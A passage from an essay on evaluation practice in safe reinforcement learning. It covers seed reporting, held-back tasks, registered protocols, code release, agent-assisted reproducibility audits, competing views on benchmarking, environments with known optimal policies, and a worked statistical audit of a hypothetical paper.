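Reporting the result of every seed requires no extra experiments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to new tasks without further training, does this for three seeds. The method A-Lag had a lower safety cost than the method Safe AD in all three seeds in two environments, and in two of three seeds in the others. If the methods were equally safe, A-Lag would still have the lower cost in all three seeds in about one environment in eight. Readers can make this calculation only because the paper gives the individual results.

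### Held-back environments and registered protocols

Authors can avoid fitting a method to its own test tasks by setting some tasks aside until the method is final. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* does this for a baseline with a fixed multiplier. The paper selects the multiplier using only training tasks, taking the value with the lowest violation rate among those whose return was not clearly below the return without a penalty. It then measures performance on separate test tasks.

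Holding tasks back for a final test adds little computing, but each task can be used this way only once. If authors revise the method after seeing a poor result, they need a new task. A method can also fail on an unfamiliar task only because its settings don't suit that task. Patterson and colleagues found that settings chosen on other tasks could make an algorithm perform worse than random actions on Lunar Lander. Authors can reduce this problem by giving every method the same small search over settings on the held-back task and fixing the selection rule beforehand.

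A registered protocol is a dated public document that lists the tasks, limits, seeds, measures and tuning rule before the final runs begin. It is meant to keep researchers from choosing a flattering measure or limit after seeing the results. Writing one takes hours of a researcher's time but no computation. The case for registration in safe RL rests mostly on this reasoning, as there seems to be no study of whether registered safe RL results hold up better than others.

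Simulations are private and quick, so authors could run an entire experiment before registering it. Registration therefore works best when someone else holds the final seeds or tasks. Registration need not restrict exploratory work, because authors can experiment freely and register only the last comparison.

### Released code and configurations

Releasing the code lets others see undocumented settings, check the baselines and change the cost limit. The release should include the exact version of every environment, the settings of every method and the raw results. For a self-constructed environment, the paper also needs a full written specification. McFadden and colleagues ask for the state space, the action space, the rules for moving between states and the reward, with reasons for each part of the reward. In the 66 cybersecurity papers they reviewed, authors most often left the state space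 unclear (in a third of papers), followed by the transition rules (27%). A safe RL paper should also specify the cost signal, the cost limit and the conditions that end an episode.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the value of released materials. The researchers asked AI agents to reproduce 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. Before any agent started, they chose one result to reproduce from each paper and set the tolerance for a match and a computing budget.

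| What the papers' authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of releasing code, because each row contains different papers and an agent without code has more work to do. Still, the differences are large, and all four agents did worst without code.

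An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper. Salunkhe and colleagues had checked that the materials for the 34 papers in the top row were available, yet the best agent failed on 20 of them. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents stopped early. Human researchers have done better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

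Releasing code does not correct a favourable cost limit or an untuned baseline, since a rerun repeats both.

### Checks by outsiders

People with no stake in a method have no reason to tune it more than its rivals. But they may use it badly, as probably happened to Sauté in CRAX, where the cost discount factor differed from the original. The method's inventors would catch such errors if they reviewed the settings before publication, though the outsiders should keep the final decision.

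Competitions are another way to avoid under-tuned baselines, because each entrant tunes their own method on a task that the organisers set. One example is the CAGE 2 challenge in network defence, whose simulated network later researchers have reused. But entrants adapt their methods to the competition's task, so the winning method may not do well on others.

Conference checklists are a less demanding form of outside scrutiny. The NeurIPS conference asks authors to describe their experimental procedures and computing resources, and some reviewers said that the answers helped them. But the answers can also mislead. In an adversarial test, rewriting the authors' explanations led an AI assistant to assess the answers more favorably, even though the papers had not changed. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe both findings in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine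 Learning Conference* and test a stricter procedure in which an AI agent runs the code.

At the STAI-X 2026 conference, authors listed a command, an expected output, a tolerance and any known limitations for each table and figure. An agent then tried to reproduce the results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise. The agent checked 133 results in 36 papers; 48 checks succeeded and 85 failed. In 68 of the failures, the agent judged that the authors did not need to act, for example because a full run would have exceeded the conference's computing budget. Three of the successful checks still revealed a problem. The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing implementations and differences between the code and the paper. They eventually closed all 20, although some results had still not been fully reproduced.

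Human review matters because auditors make mistakes too. According to Dong and colleagues, organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

These audits mainly test whether the code produces the published numbers. A safe RL audit would also have to change the limit, draw new seeds and tune the baselines. An agent that can run the original code could do much of this, but the STAI-X trial did not test whether it can.

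### Three positions on benchmarking

Tomilin and colleagues argue for shared benchmark suites, as Ray and colleagues did with Safety Gym. They believe that common benchmarks drive progress and that slow simulation is the main obstacle to good experiments. Fast simulators make it practical to tune every method, repeat runs and test on many tasks. Their full evaluation of CRAX took two weeks on one H100 GPU, and they estimate that the same amount of training on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. They also gave CRAX three difficulty levels, so that current methods can learn the easiest tasks while the hardest leave room for improvement.

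Jordan and colleagues argue that rankings take too much computation to establish reliably and are not very informative, because they show which algorithm did well but not why. Of 144 empirical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% ran benchmarks, but only 35% ran controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which Jordan and colleagues call *scientific tests*. They would make such tests the main evidence and keep benchmarks as looser checks that an idea also works in other settings.

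In their example, they asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. They ran each algorithm 100 times in a small four-room maze where they could calculate the best possible behaviour. Starting episodes in rarely visited places improved behaviour across the maze, but none of the methods came close to the optimum. A safe RL version might test whether the proportional term in PID-Lagrangian works by reacting before past violations have built up. If so, its advantage should grow when costs change quickly and shrink when they change slowly.

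Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark from a *test environment*, such as the simulator in which an engineer develops a controller for one robot. A benchmark represents a wider class of problems, so an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on similar tasks. They want researchers to justify their choice of benchmark with measurable properties instead of intuitive labels such as "legged robot". One existing measure, the effective horizon, estimates how hard it is to explore an Atari game.

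Building a simulator for one's own robot is ordinary engineering, and the result needs no wider justification unless a paper uses the simulator as evidence about safe RL in general. The slope of the return-cost frontier could serve as a measurable property of safe RL tasks, but it depends on the units of reward and cost, so it would need rescaling before tasks could be compared.

The positions conflict most clearly over how much computing is needed. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most experiments because their intervals narrowed only slowly after five. Jordan and colleagues found that reliable rankings can take 100 to 1,000 seeds. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of seeds, CRAX's two-week evaluation would take 20 weeks with 100 seeds and almost four years with 1,000. A large laboratory could manage the 100-seed evaluation with several graphics processors. Fast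 simulation therefore weakens Jordan and colleagues' objection but does not remove it when methods perform similarly.

The two groups also disagree about simple environments. Jordan and colleagues see a small maze as an advantage because fewer factors can confound the result, but Voelcker and colleagues would ask which larger problems the maze represents. They also would not accept a widely used suite merely because it is standard, since their two Hopper tasks both came from standard suites and produced different rankings.

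Jordan and colleagues have the better starting point for most safety claims, because a paper that explains why its method reduces violations gives readers a way to predict where it will fail. But an engineer who must choose between two methods this month needs a comparison at the relevant limit, which an explanation of the mechanism cannot provide.

### Environments with a known optimal policy

In most environments, nobody knows the highest return achievable within the cost limit. Two proposals from 2026 avoid this problem by choosing a policy first and then building an environment in which it is optimal.

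Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate the optimal policy π* as a random neural network. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \psi(s_t + a_t W + b)$$

where W and b are fixed random numbers and ψ folds the result back into the range from 0 to 1. The reward depends on how close the agent's action is to the optimal one:

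$$r_t = \max(0,\ 1 - 4m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the average absolute difference between the agent's action and the optimal action. A perfect match earns 1, and an average error of 0.25 or more earns nothing. In an episode of 100 steps the maximum return is therefore 100, and anyone can calculate exactly how far an agent falls short. The simplicity has a price: since a perfect match earns 1 in every state, the agent never has to give up reward now to earn more later.

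Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, allow for such long-term trade-offs. They choose a policy π and a function V(s), the total future penalty expected from state s, and then construct movement rules and a penalty c that fit them. (This penalty is a negative reward, not a separate measure of harm.) The check uses the quantity

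$$R(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. If R is zero for the policy's own action in every state and never negative for any other action, no policy can do better. Outsiders can repeat this check without trusting the designers. The learner never sees V or π, and Ouerdane and colleagues advise keeping the final evaluation seeds private as well.

Neither proposal includes a cost limit. Pleiss and colleagues mention safe RL only as a future direction. The proposal by Ouerdane and colleagues can handle the abrupt changes in behaviour that constraints often cause, but not a limit on expected total harm.

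A designer could add one with a short argument. Take a 100-step environment of the kind Pleiss and colleagues propose, mark some states as unsafe, and give each unsafe step a cost of 1 and an extra reward of 2. If G is the original return, then every policy satisfies

$$J_r = G + 2J_c \le 100 + 2J_c$$

Suppose the built-in policy spends an average of 10 steps per episode in unsafe states. Its return is 100 + 20 = 120, and if the designer sets d = 10, no feasible policy can do better. Readers would then see that a feasible baseline with a return of 70 is 50 short of the optimum, and would suspect poor tuning.

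A task can have a known optimum and still be unrealistic. Ouerdane and colleagues warn that researchers could overfit to their tasks, and that success on them does not show that a method is ready for use. A team could also generate many such environments and report only those that suit its method.

### Auditing an invented paper

Suppose a team proposes method M and tests it in a warehouse simulator it built. The team trains M and PPO-Lagrangian with three seeds each at a cost limit of d = 25, leaving PPO-Lagrangian at its library defaults. M has a mean return of 18 and PPO-Lagrangian 15, each with a standard deviation of 3 across seeds. M's mean final cost is 21, with a standard deviation of 6. The team concludes that M "outperforms existing safe RL methods".

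With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for M's average cost runs from about 6 to 36, so the data do not establish that M is feasible. A comparison of this size would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a true difference in return of 3. The following additions would be close to the minimum for a credible claim.

1. Narrow the claim to "M earns more than PPO-Lagrangian within the cost limit on navigation tasks".
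2. Add one public task, such as the Point robot's Goal task, at the recommended limits of 15 and 40, and a second limit in the warehouse.
3. Try five settings for each method in each environment, with three seeds per setting. This takes 60 runs.
4. Before the final runs, publish the selection rule and name the warehouse at d = 25 as the main comparison.
5. Run 16 new seeds of both methods in both environments at both limits. This takes 128 runs.
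6. Release the simulator, the code, all settings and the result of every run.

The earlier formula gives 7.84 × (3² + 3²) / 3² ≈ 16 seeds. If M's average cost and spread stay the same, the interval for its cost shrinks to between 18 and 24, which is below the limit.

At 23 core-hours per run, the 188 runs take about 4,300 core-hours, or 11 days on a 16-core computer. The original six runs took 138 core-hours. The increase is large, but most research groups could complete the 188 runs.

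The team should require a statistically significant lead only in the main comparison, and no reversal in the other three combinations of environment and limit. Even if M's true lead were 3 everywhere, it would pass all four significance tests only about 41% of the time, assuming independent tests. With 16 seeds, a true lead of 3 would appear as a deficit only about once in 400 comparisons, so a reversal would be a strong sign that M's advantage depends on the task or the limit. If M wins in the warehouse but loses on the Goal task, the team can still claim an advantage in its warehouse, but not on navigation tasks in general.
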